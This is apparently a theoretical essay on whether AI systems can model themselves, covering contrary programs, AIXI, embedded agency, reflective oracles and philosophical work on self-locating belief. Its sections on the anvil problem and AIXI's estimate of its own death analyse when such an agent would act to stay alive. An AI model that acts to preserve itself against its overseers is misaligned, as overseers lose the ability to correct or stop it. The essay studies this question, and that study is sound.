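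Michael Scriven's version, from 1965, is closer to the contrary program. The person has the same information as the predictor, works out the prediction herself without anyone announcing it, and does the opposite. Scriven inferred that the information must imply either a false prediction or none. Rummens and Cuypers point out that he confused what the information implies with what a particular system can derive from it. Program $c$ shows the difference. Its text, which includes the text of $P$, and its input together determine what it will print. $Q$ can derive that output, but $P$ can't return it, because $c$ reverses whatever $P$ returns.

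Other philosophers, including David Lewis and I. J. Good, thought the outcome depended on which side calculated faster. Speed doesn't matter for the contrary program, because $c$ waits for $P$ to finish before it prints anything. Rummens and Cuypers make speed irrelevant for the voter too, by requiring the prediction at a set time before the vote. Without a deadline, a very fast predictor could succeed by waiting until the voter had no time left to react, though that would hardly be a prediction.

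Takács draws a much stronger conclusion from the paradox, that "scientific determinism" contradicts itself. This may be right if the term means that some system inside the universe could predict and announce everything that will happen. But determinism itself can't be contradictory, because the contrary program is deterministic and anyone can write and run one.

### Why deciding doesn't require self-prediction

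Ismael's own explanation has two parts. First, a full set of physical laws fixes the future only together with the total state of the world, and a predictor inside the world can never establish that it has all the facts, however many it collects. Second, when every route from the past to the predicted event runs through the prediction, the predictor has to predict its own prediction, revise it accordingly, and then start again.

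For programs, the second part alone is enough. A deterministic program's text and input fully determine its output, so $P$ receives complete information about $c$ and still gets it wrong.

Ismael also noticed that the same feedback can help. Suppose someone asks a machine, "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?" Neither "yes" nor "no" can be correct, because displaying either one makes the other the true answer. But if the question is "What answer are you about to display?", every reply is correct. She thinks a decision resembles the second case. Other people may find someone's decision hard to predict, but the person deciding can't get it wrong, because whatever that person settles on is the decision. That person can leave the decision open, work out what would follow from each option, and then pick one.

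The planner in the box does this in a very simple way when it compares the chances of food from pressing and from waiting. At no point does it need a forecast of which action it will choose, so it has nothing to simulate and no regress to fall into. (People who announce forecasts about elections or share prices meet the same feedback, but they don't usually get to choose the outcome.)

The physicist Seth Lloyd offered a different account of why people feel free, arguing that nobody can in general find out what they will decide without doing something at least as complex as deciding. Ismael rejects this account and replies that an easy method of prediction wouldn't change much, because a person could look at the prediction and do the opposite. I think the reply is correct, but Lloyd's point is still a separate limit. The computation needed for a self-simulation is a problem even for a program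 that would act as predicted. Ismael's concern is that a system can use the prediction to act against it, which would be possible even if the simulation took no computation.

### True statements without simulation

A program can still contain true information about itself. The 41-character program gives its own length correctly by counting the characters in its text, without simulating its own run. A program whose loops all run a fixed number of times could determine from its text that it will finish. Even the contrary program could store the true statements that it always prints 0 or 1 and that $P$ is wrong about it.

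A self-description can also be approximate. A forecasting program that keeps a log can calculate that its temperature forecasts were off by two degrees on average last winter, and widen its error margins. This takes only the log and a little arithmetic, and the result may be useful even if next winter turns out differently.

Programmers built partial self-descriptions into working systems decades ago. Maes argues in *Computational reflection* that such descriptions are always partial, because a representation never contains complete information about the thing it represents, and because a system that modifies itself must leave some core unchanged to keep running.

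One of her examples comes from MYCIN, a medical program that applied rules to facts about a patient. One rule was roughly this: if it is not known whether any factors interfere with the patient's bleeding, conclude that there are none. The condition is about the program's own information rather than the patient's blood. Such a rule could easily be applied too early, since nothing is known at the start of a consultation, so the software that ran the rules included special code to hold it back until every ordinary rule that might answer the question had been tried.

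In another example, a function written in the programming language Zeta-LISP climbs a family tree from each item to its parent, looking for an item with a certain attribute. If a user has made the tree circular by mistake, the function loops until it uses up its working memory. A monitor then interrupts it and retraces the links, listing the items it passes. If an item comes up twice, the monitor stops the search and reports the error. If the tree is merely very large, the monitor gives the function more memory and lets it continue. Turing showed that no monitor could catch every endless computation, but this one needs to recognise only circles in a finite tree.

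### Naming, inspecting and acting on a description

MYCIN's rule and a quine both involve self-reference but have little else in common. Brian Cantwell Smith's *Varieties of Self-Reference* (1986) helps distinguish them. According to Rapaport, in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Smith starts from the idea that much of what a representation conveys depends on circumstances it doesn't mention. For example, "there's a bear to the right" means the speaker's right, but no word in the sentence stands for the speaker.

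This works until the speaker has to communicate with someone in different circumstances. If two robots face each other and one transmits "obstacle to the right", the other will look on the wrong side. The first robot needs to turn "to the right" into "to the right of me", and then perhaps into "to the right of robot 7". Smith called this ability to use a name for oneself autonymy. The name has to be connected to what the system does. If the robot steers left when its model contains "obstacle to the right", it should also do so when the model contains "obstacle to the right of me".

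Introspection, in Smith's sense, is a system's ability to make some of its internal structure explicit, so that it can reason about that structure. MYCIN's rule does this on a small scale by using the fact that the program has not reached a conclusion. A system could have this ability with no name for itself. It is also possible for a robot to call itself "robot 7" but be unable to inspect any of its reasoning.

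Smith required a causal connection for both. Maes explains the idea with a robot arm and a record of its position. If someone pushes the arm, the record changes, and if the program changes the record, the arm moves. When the record describes the system itself, a change in the description changes what the system does, and a change in the system updates the description. (Smith kept the word "reflection" for something more ambitious, a system that can also represent itself in relation to the surrounding world, for instance by considering whether its data represent that world faithfully. Maes wrote that nobody had yet built one.)

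A quine fails this test. Python treats anything after a `#` as a comment and ignores it. If you add `#hi` to the end of the 31-character program, it still prints the original 31 characters, without the comment, so it is no longer a quine. Its description was accurate because someone had arranged the characters carefully, and nothing in the program keeps the description up to date.

The contrary program comes closer, because its output depends on what $P$ returns for its own text. But neither program has a world model, so neither is self-aware in Byrnes's sense. MYCIN is harder to classify. It represented a patient and had a rule about its own information, but it did not represent that information as part of the world. Whether it had a flagged entry depends on whether we count the rule as part of its world model.

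The planner has no copy of its own code, no name for itself, and no way to report its length in characters. But its model of the box includes a variable for its own next action, which is all Byrnes's definition requires. A quine is also deterministic and describes its own code completely, but it has no model that could contain such a variable.

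## World models with and without the system's own actions

The planner that controls the lever has an entry for its next action, but no information about how it usually acts or what it runs on. A world model could leave out even that entry or contain more, such as an estimate of what the system will do tomorrow. Formulas make these differences easier to see.

A pure predictor's model, $P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, has no term for actions.

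An agent has to estimate what would follow from each of its possible actions. Let $a_t$ be its action at step $t$, $e_t$ the percept it then receives (an observation, usually with a reward), and $h_t$ the history of all earlier actions and percepts. Its model can take the form

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

which is the probability of the next percept given the history and the action. The action has no probability of its own here. The agent can put in "press" or "wait" and read off the result, but the model doesn't estimate which of them the agent will choose.

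An embedded agent, one that is part of the world it models, can estimate that as well. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe agents with a single model that yields two probabilities at each step:

$$\rho(a_t \mid h_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \rho(e_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

They call the probability of the action the agent's self-model and the probability of the percept its environment model.

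### Does Solomonoff induction contain itself?

Solomonoff induction is a pure predictor with unlimited computing power. It starts from a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns probabilities to every possible series of data, and adds up their predictions:

$$M(x_1 \dots x_n) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(x_1 \dots x_n)$$

Here $\nu$ is a hypothesis and $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of its shortest description. A hypothesis that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. As data arrive, hypotheses that gave the data a low probability lose weight to the others. If one of the hypotheses generated the data, the mixture's predictions converge on that hypothesis's predictions.

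The commenter who thought Solomonoff induction couldn't be aware of itself relied on the fact that the mixture is uncomputable while its hypotheses are computable. The contrary program from the last section shows why the mixture is uncomputable. Suppose the list contains every hypothesis whose probabilities a program can compute, and suppose some program can also compute $M$. Then another program can produce a contrary sequence by computing $M$'s probabilities for the next bit at each step and adding whichever bit is less likely. $M$ gives each of these bits a probability of at most one half, so it gives the first $n$ of them a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. But the program that produces the sequence is one of the hypotheses, with some fixed weight $w$, and it predicts every bit correctly. $M$ must therefore give the first $n$ bits a probability of at least $w$, however large $n$ is. If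 $w$ is 1/1,000, the contradiction appears at the tenth bit, since $2^{-10}$ is 1/1,024. So no program can compute $M$, and $M$ can't be on its own list.

But the usual version of the theory has a longer list. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, it includes hypotheses whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the right value. $M$ is one of these, so it is on the longer list. The contrary sequence no longer causes trouble, because a program that has only rising estimates of two bits' probabilities can't determine which will end up lower. The commenter's technical point therefore holds for the short list but not the long one.

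Even when $M$ is missing from its list, its predictions about itself needn't be bad. *Embedded Agency* notes that this kind of mixture does almost as well as any hypothesis it contains, whatever process produces the data. For example, its total loss is at most ten bits more than that of a hypothesis with a weight of 1/1,024. If the mixture contains a rough description of the inductor that predicts its behaviour fairly well, the mixture will soon predict that behaviour about as well.

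The definition of Solomonoff induction doesn't settle whether the system is self-aware in Byrnes's sense. A hypothesis that matches $M$ exactly only assigns probabilities to data, and nothing in it marks them as the system's own. Byrnes's correction in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* moves the question to the predictive program that the imaginary computer selects. Suppose that program predicts news stories about an AI project in Mexico by modelling the project. It might treat this model like its model of a river, or it might use it to get information about its own processing. Both versions could assign the same probabilities to every series of data, and the sum above would then treat them as a single hypothesis.

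### AIXI, an agent outside its world

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a theoretical agent that uses the same kind of mixture to choose actions. *Embedded Agency* gives its rule as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The rule is easier to read from right to left. Each $q$ is a program for a possible environment, which a universal computer $U$ runs on the agent's actions to produce observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The sum on the right adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce a particular series of observations and rewards, where a program of $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present step $k$ to the last step $m$. The alternating sums average over what the environment may do,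 and the maxima select the agent's best action at every later step. The first arg max then returns the action to take now.

Every $q$ takes actions as input, but the formula does not describe where the actions come from. It takes a maximum in each place where it might have described the agent. AIXI therefore has an action variable, which makes it self-aware by Byrnes's definition, but it has no model of the mechanism that chooses its actions. None of its hypotheses could be an exact model of AIXI either, because the agent that maximises over the mixture is too hard to compute to be on the longer list, even though the mixture itself is on it.

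*Embedded Agency* calls such agents dualistic because they stand outside the environment and exchange only actions and percepts with it, like Alexei playing his video game. The paper's other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no guaranteed boundary between input and output, and she is smaller than her environment and made of the same materials. She can reason about and improve herself, but she must also consider what other things in the world may do to her.

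*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) points out that AIXI's environments can respond to what AIXI has done but not to its policy, the rule by which it would act in each situation. For example, a casino might inspect a gambling program before opening and pay for a lever press only if the program was unlikely to press. The payment would then depend on the program's policy as well as its action, and AIXI has no hypothesis in which that happens. Nothing prevents such an inspection when the agent and the casino are part of the same world.

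### The anvil problem

Suppose AIXI, or a close approximation to it, controls a robot that is about to drop an anvil on its own computer. According to Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), AIXI has no hypothesis in which its future choices depend on a material object that an anvil could change. Even with a camera pointed at its memory chips, AIXI could learn to predict the picture of the chips and still not expect damage to them to corrupt its memories.

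A character called Xia in *The Problem with AIXI* suggests solving this by reducing the rewards a little when the robot starts to lift the anvil, and rewarding it for moving away when it starts to play near a volcano. This might well work for anvils and volcanoes, but the trainer has to foresee each kind of danger or hope that AIXI generalises from the ones covered in training. AIXI would learn that anvils lower its rewards, which is useful but isn't why they are dangerous.

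AIXI can represent at least one kind of death. Some of its environment programs stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it will die. For example, if AIXI gives one percept a probability of 0.5 and the only other possible percept 0.3, its estimated chance of death is 0.2.

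AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying can fall simply because it has survived. Suppose it assigns equal probability to two hypotheses: that its surroundings are safe, and that they kill it with probability 0.1 at each step. Its estimate for the first step is 0.05. After it survives twenty steps, the dangerous hypothesis keeps only $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, of its original weight, and the estimate falls to about 0.01. The paper proves that this estimate converges to zero as long as AIXI keeps receiving percepts, although it may stay high for actions AIXI has not taken, such as touching an anvil.

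Whether that wariness makes AIXI avoid the anvil depends on the reward values an engineer chose. In the rule above, a future that stops early adds nothing to the sum, so dying counts the same as receiving zero reward. AIXI therefore has a reason to stay alive if all the rewards are positive, but death is the best available result if they are all negative.

AIXI can also represent a cut wire between its computer and the robot's arm, as an environment in which its actions stop having any effect. But it can't represent damage to the process that chooses those actions. Its rule takes a maximum over actions at every future step, which amounts to assuming that it will keep selecting the best action even after the anvil has landed. This doesn't prove that AIXI would drop the anvil, since it might learn in other ways to avoid heavy objects, but nothing in its model guarantees that it would learn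 to avoid them.

A commenter on Byrnes's post raised the anvil problem against the self-unaware oracle, arguing that the boundary between a system and its surroundings exists only in our models. This is a fair warning about the hardware, but a weaker objection to the oracle's ignorance of itself, because Byrnes wanted a system that gives no thought to preserving itself, and an oracle that only writes answers to disk does not choose physical actions that might destroy it.

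### Learning from one's own actions

The embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe assign probabilities to whole universes rather than environments. A universe, in their sense, is a hypothesis about how the agent behaves as well as how its surroundings respond. Suppose there are two, A and B, with a prior probability of 0.5 each. In A the agent presses the lever with probability 0.9, and in B with probability 0.3. Before acting, the agent expects to press with probability

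$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$$

It presses. By Bayes's rule, the probability of A is now

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.6} = 0.75$$

and B has the remaining 0.25. The probability that the agent will press again is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.75$. After a second press, the probability of A rises to 0.9.

An AIXI-type agent learns nothing from the press alone, so its probabilities for the two environments stay at 0.5. It treats the press as its own free choice, which needs no explanation, and changes its beliefs only when it receives a percept.

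The difference can affect what the agent expects to happen. Suppose an engineer made both the box and the program, and set the program to press more often in boxes where pressing is more likely to bring food. In A, pressing brings food with probability 0.8, and in B with probability 0.4. The AIXI type expects food after its first press with probability $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$. The embedded agent takes its own press as evidence for A and expects food with probability $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. If the engineer did set things up that way, 0.7 is the better estimate.

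Decision theories disagree about whether the agent should press *because* pressing would be good news about the box. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action, whereas causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential approach, partly because it allows new kinds of cooperation. For example, two copies of one program might play a game in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. An agent that gives its copy a fixed probability $c$ of cooperating expects $3c$ from cooperating and $4c + 1$ from defecting, so it defects. An embedded agent convinced that its copy will make the same choice expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

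Their other reason is that current machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for causal interventions. This is a reason of convenience and wouldn't persuade a causal decision theorist, who would reply that pressing a lever can't change what the engineer did last week. An embedded agent could follow causal decision theory by not treating its present action as evidence while it plans. The choice of decision theory doesn't affect whether a model can include an estimate of the agent's own behaviour.

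Meulemans and colleagues also concede that an engineer could copy the behaviour of their best-planning embedded agent exactly, using an AIXI-type agent with a single environment hypothesis, $\rho(e_t \mid h_t, a_t)$, written in as a fixed law. The copy would choose the same actions as the original, so, as with the planner and the lookup table, an observer couldn't tell from behaviour which model an agent has. But the copy would be certain about its environment, while the original is uncertain about which universe it is in.

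An agent may also have a self-model without using it to plan. Suppose lifting the anvil earns 1 point immediately, and pressing the lever earns 1 point on each of the next ten turns. If the robot lifts the anvil, the anvil will fall on the computer, and the program will then press the lever only half the time. The self-model may predict this correctly, but the best-planning agent replaces the self-model with whatever policy it is considering. It therefore plans to press on all ten turns, and values lifting the anvil at 11 points and leaving it alone at 10. Meulemans and colleagues describe another agent, which chooses only its present action freely and uses the self-model to predict its later ones. If this agent expects to press reliably while undamaged, it values lifting the anvil at $1 + 5 = 6$ points and leaving it alone at 10, so it leaves the anvil alone.

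### When the agent is sure what it will do

A self-model can also cause trouble. If the agent is certain that it will press, the probability of waiting is zero, and the probability of food given waiting is

$$P(\text{food} \mid \text{wait}) = \frac{P(\text{food and wait})}{P(\text{wait})} = \frac{0}{0}$$

which has no value. The agent can no longer compare its options. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring that every possible history have some probability above zero. One extra universe in which the agent acts at random is enough.

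The fraction is then defined, but its value may not be sensible. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that is almost certain to take the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would do many harmful things. It therefore expects disaster from the right path and always goes left, even though the right path may be pleasant. The agent's estimate is correct as a conditional probability but useless for deciding which way to go.

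Agents that reason by proof can go wrong more dramatically. Suppose a program has its own source code and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It looks for a proof that taking the five would bring more money than taking the ten. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Consider the statement "if the program takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". If this statement had a proof, the program would find it and take the five. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The program can prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the five.

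Emmy could avoid some of these errors by occasionally acting at random and observing what happens, provided she can't predict when she will do it. But an unpredictable action may have different consequences from the same action done out of habit. *Embedded Agency* imagines a candidate for a security job whose interviewer can read her source code. She might go unpunished for a single random theft, but the interviewer wouldn't hire her if her code showed that she was the sort of program that steals.

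The planner in the box avoids these problems because it has no estimate of its own choice. Leaving the action free creates a gap in a model, but it is also a simple way to keep every option open for comparison.

### Reflective oracles

The calculation with universes A and B worked because one of them could be correct. For a real embedded agent, the correct universe contains the agent itself, including the mixture it uses to make predictions. A mixture has a "grain of truth" if it gives some weight to the process that generates the data. This is difficult to arrange for agents that model each other. Adding the first agent's policy to the second agent's list of hypotheses may change the second agent's policy. That changed policy then has to go on the first agent's list, which may change the first agent's policy in turn.

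In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues avoided this circularity with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers whether a program's probability of producing a given output is above or below a given threshold, even if the program consults the same oracle. When the probability exactly equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

The contrary program shows why this helps. Suppose it asks the oracle whether it will print 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always prints 0, and if the oracle always answers no, the program always prints 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time. The oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half, so its answers are consistent, though the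 program is no longer deterministic.

An AIXI whose environments can consult a reflective oracle is no harder to compute than those environments, so its hypotheses can include other agents like it. No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, but Jan Leike and colleagues showed that a program can approximate one ever more closely. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, but seriously limited because the agent still has unlimited computing power. *Embedded Agency* makes the same criticism. A reflective oracle doesn't solve Emmy's problem of being smaller than her world.

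### Self-AIXI and joint AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. For each action it could take now, it predicts its later actions from the second set, and it picks the action with the highest expected reward. Its predictions of its own behaviour come to include the improvements from choosing this way, and under certain assumptions it eventually acts as well as AIXI.

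It doesn't let what it learns about itself affect what it believes about the world. The lever example makes this visible. After the first press, and before any food arrives, the agents have these estimates:

| Agent | Chance that it presses again | Chance of food from the first press |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI type | no estimate | 0.6 |
| Self-AIXI | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Embedded agent | 0.75 | 0.7 |

For this reason, Meulemans and colleagues count Self-AIXI as separate from its environment, despite its self-model. They also note that Catt and colleagues assumed, but did not prove, that a suitable set of policies could include Self-AIXI's own. In 2025 they showed that reflective oracles supply such a set, as did Wyeth, Hutter and others. Meulemans and colleagues also built an alternative, a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that can consult it.

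Wyeth and Hutter's more direct approach, joint AIXI, uses one Solomonoff mixture to predict the whole series of actions and percepts, as though some program generated both, and then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail, and nobody had analysed it in detail.

Wyeth and Hutter found that the joint mixture can fail in a very simple environment, where each percept repeats the agent's last action as a 0 or a 1. AIXI's mixture contains the program "repeat the action", which gains weight with each correct prediction. In the joint mixture, a hypothesis's weight also depends on how well it predicted the actions. They show that for some series of actions the joint mixture never settles on the "repeat the action" rule, and the probability it gives to the whole series of percepts falls to zero.

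No program could produce such a series of actions. Wyeth and Hutter have an imaginary adversary choose them, because joint AIXI's actual choices come from a process outside its hypotheses and they had no useful guarantee about those choices. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose actions like these, so the result shows only that a general guarantee is missing.

Normalising the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol gives a more encouraging result. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and normalising divides each by their total, so that 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25. The joint mixture then learns to predict the percepts of any deterministic environment in its class, whatever the actions are, as long as the percepts keep coming. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

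### Two tests for agency

All the agents above pass the test that the commenter proposed on Byrnes's post, since each has a free parameter for its action and a way to rank the predicted results. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different test, under which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

In their example, a mouse chooses between two squares, with ice on the floor. It reaches the square it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips to the other with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right therefore brings cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and going left with probability 0.3. If someone changes the chance of cheese on the right to 0.1, and the mouse learns of the change from repeated trials,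 it starts going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it doesn't adapt when someone widens the pipe.

Whether a system passes the test for being an agent depends on what one includes in it. If a heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold. But designers who had known about the heater would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most reinforcement-learning systems. Once training is over and the policy is fixed, the policy alone usually fails the test, but the policy and its training process together pass. They consider this a useful insight, because simple agents often get much of their direction from the process that made them.

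The two tests can give different results. The lookup table with 29,282 rows takes the chances of food as part of its input, and it switches to waiting as soon as its input shows that pressing is no longer worthwhile. It therefore passes the test in *Discovering Agents*, although it has no world model or free parameter. A planner whose chances of food are fixed in its code passes the commenter's test, because it tries out both actions in its model and compares the results. But its chances can't be updated when the box is rewired, so it keeps pressing after the bell and, considered without its programmer, fails the test in *Discovering Agents*.

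The test in *Discovering Agents* seems more useful for predicting a system's behavior, because experimenters can apply it without looking inside the system. The free parameter matters more for Byrnes's distinction, because it is part of a world model and marks something as the system's to set. Neither test requires the system to represent the machinery that makes its choices.

A free parameter also separates an embedded agent from a mere record of one. Multiplying the self-model by the environment model gives the joint probability of the next action and percept, so $\rho$ has the same form as a pure predictor whose data include the actions. An engineer could copy $\rho$ into a second computer that only reads the agent's log. After the first press, both machines would give a probability of 0.75 that the agent presses again, but only the agent would be predicting its own next action, even though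 the two models are identical.

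## Knowing a description and knowing that it describes oneself

A reader could not tell from a complete printout of the agent's model whether it came from the agent or from the second computer that only reads the agent's log. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* makes the general claim that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person perspective, which would explain why. Byrnes supported this claim only with the comparison to Hume, but philosophers had argued for much the same claim forty years earlier, using people as their examples.

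John Perry followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every trip around the counter. Then Perry realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to straighten it. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) asks what he came to believe at that moment.

The obvious way to state the belief that made John Perry stop is "I am making a mess", and it is hard to state it without the word "I". "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. "De Gaulle is making a mess" would explain it just as well if he had believed he was de Gaulle. Perry also tries "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi", which has the same problem. It also might not describe him. If he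 had shaved that morning and forgotten, the description would be false of him, but he would still have been right that he was making a mess.

Words such as "I", "here" and "now" are indexicals, whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry called "I" essential because his behaviour cannot be explained without it.

A person can also point at himself without realising that he is the person he is pointing at. Suppose there had been mirrors at the ends of the counter, and Perry had seen a man with a torn sack without recognising himself. He could have pointed and said, truly, "He is making a mess", and he would then have walked faster to catch the man.

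Byrnes wanted to keep his oracle in roughly this position. To improve it, programmers would hold up "a giant mirror", tell the system that the mirror shows a self-unaware oracle, and ask how scientists might make such a system better. They could also film the system doing a calculation and give it the video. If Byrnes is right, the system could learn a great deal about the machine in the video without making Perry's discovery.

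Perry's own solution separates what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same belief state, and that state leads each to look in their own cart. But each believes something about a different person. Anyone can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state.

### The two gods

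In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who know exactly which possible world they live in, and therefore know every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is.

By a proposition Lewis means a set of possible worlds, the ones where it is true. This makes the gods' problem easy to state. Write $(w, g)$ for the possibility of being inhabitant $g$ of world $w$. Learning a proposition $A$ rules out every pair whose world is not in $A$:

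$$(w, g) \text{ survives} \iff w \in A$$

The condition doesn't mention $g$. If the gods' world is $w$, then $(w, g_1)$ and $(w, g_2)$ are either both kept or both ruled out, however many propositions the gods learn. To rule out just one, a god would have to ascribe to himself a property that only one of them has, such as living on the tallest mountain. Lewis concluded that all belief consists in ascribing properties to oneself. Even someone who believes that a glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. He called such beliefs *de se*, Latin for "about oneself".

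If third-person information means propositions in this sense, Byrnes's claim is correct, and the condition above more or less proves it. But most thinkers have other information as well. Lewis discusses Rudolf Lingens, a character of Perry's who has lost his memory and is wandering around the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, and still doesn't know who or where he is. But he can see the shelves in front of him. If his reading convinces him that exactly one person in the world is seeing such shelves, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens in aisle five on floor six, he can work out the rest. He needs only a little information about his own situation for the books to give him much more. (The comparison with Hume holds here too, since someone who accepts a single "ought" can derive many others from it with the help of facts.)

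A computer that receives data is more like Lingens than like a god. The Spanish error message could help a program estimate where it was running because the program treated the message as coming from its own machine. A predictor has to estimate what comes next in its own data stream, so it has something like Lingens's view of the shelves. Byrnes's claim therefore holds for an oracle only if the oracle never uses its data as evidence about where the data are arriving.

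### Are the puzzles about the self at all?

In *The Inessential Indexical*, Cappelen and Dever (2013) think that philosophers have concluded far too much from these examples. They point out that replacing one term with another for the same thing can also make an explanation of action fail when nobody is thinking about themselves.

Suppose the supermarket's manager wants to speak to whoever is spilling sugar. She has known all morning that John Perry is in the store, but she calls his name over the loudspeaker only when she learns that he is the one spilling it. "She came to believe that John Perry was spilling sugar" explains the call. "She came to believe that the person spilling sugar was spilling sugar" does not, though both sentences are about the same man. Puzzles like this go back to Gottlob Frege, who noticed that someone can believe that Hesperus is bright without believing that Phosphorus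 is, although both are names for Venus. Cappelen and Dever regard the two gods as another case of Frege's puzzle.

Morgan (2023) illustrates the sceptical position with mammals native to Wyoming or France. They share important features, such as warm blood, but only those that all mammals share. Sceptics say that thoughts about oneself likewise share important features, but none that distinguish them from other thoughts. In an abstract for the Stockholm Philosophy Colloquium, Ofra Magidor said she aimed to debunk a myth, chiefly Lewis's view that thoughts about oneself require philosophers to add a position within the world to their account of belief. She published the argument as *The Myth of the De Se* (2015).

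The sceptics are right about some of the famous cases. In *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, Ninan describes Heimson, a madman who believes that he is David Hume. Lewis used Heimson against the theory that beliefs are sets of possible worlds, because there is no possible world in which Heimson is Hume. But Heimson's supportive wife may also believe that Heimson is Hume, and her belief raises the same problem even though it isn't about herself.

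Ninan still thinks that thoughts about oneself raise a problem of their own. Philosophers expect the content of a belief both to help explain what people do and to settle whether they agree. He argues that no single thing can do both. Two shoppers who each think "I am making a mess" will both check their own carts, so a content that explains their behaviour should be the same for both. But they don't thereby agree, since each may think the other's cart is fine. Perry and a bystander can agree that Perry is making a mess, but only Perry has a reason to check his own cart. I find this a convincing answer to the claim that everything reduces to Frege's puzzle.

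It doesn't settle what an agent needs. Stokke separates the claim that intentional action requires thoughts about oneself from the claim that such thoughts require a new theory of belief. Byrnes's distinction depends much more on the first claim.

### What a program needs in order to act

Cappelen and Dever deny that action requires thoughts about oneself, and they offer a model of how an agent could act without them. Each agent has an inventory of actions it can perform. It forms an intention in third-person terms, and the action follows if the intention matches an item in the inventory; otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't need to represent itself or even notice the match. Someone sending a fax, for example, has to represent the buttons and their positions, but not the finger that presses them.

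Ruth Millikan had already made a similar argument in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990). A person reaching for a button has to allow for its distance. But the relation between "I" and the person who says it is just identity, which nobody has to allow for when reaching.

A warehouse with two robots shows how the model might work. Robots A and B run the same program on the same database, and both aim to keep the total damage low. A crate is about to fall on A, which would do 10 units of damage. A can roll aside, but it will spill its load, which does 2 units of damage. B can press a button to stop the crane without causing any damage. The robots have the same third-person information and the same goals, yet they should do different things.

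On Perry's view, the two robots have to get into different states, and A might express its state as "the crate is falling on me". On Cappelen and Dever's view, both robots can search through the combinations and find the same best plan, in which A stays put and B presses the button. B presses it because "B presses the button" is in B's inventory but not in A's. This would work, and an engineer could build it fairly easily.

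But the inventory now serves the same function as the word "I". Someone had to install B's inventory in B, and if a technician swapped the two robots' inventories, A would try to press a button it can't reach. The connection from the plan to the motors, rather than the world model, still links a description to a machine. The model marks both robots' moves as open to choice, and that flag is enough for Byrnes's definition, but the model contains nothing about which robot is doing the computing.

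If a human crane operator who presses the button 60 percent of the time replaces B, staying put has an expected loss of $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ and rolling aside has a loss of 2, so A should roll. The program can predict the operator's action but can't choose it. Its model therefore has to separate the moves the program determines from those it can only predict.

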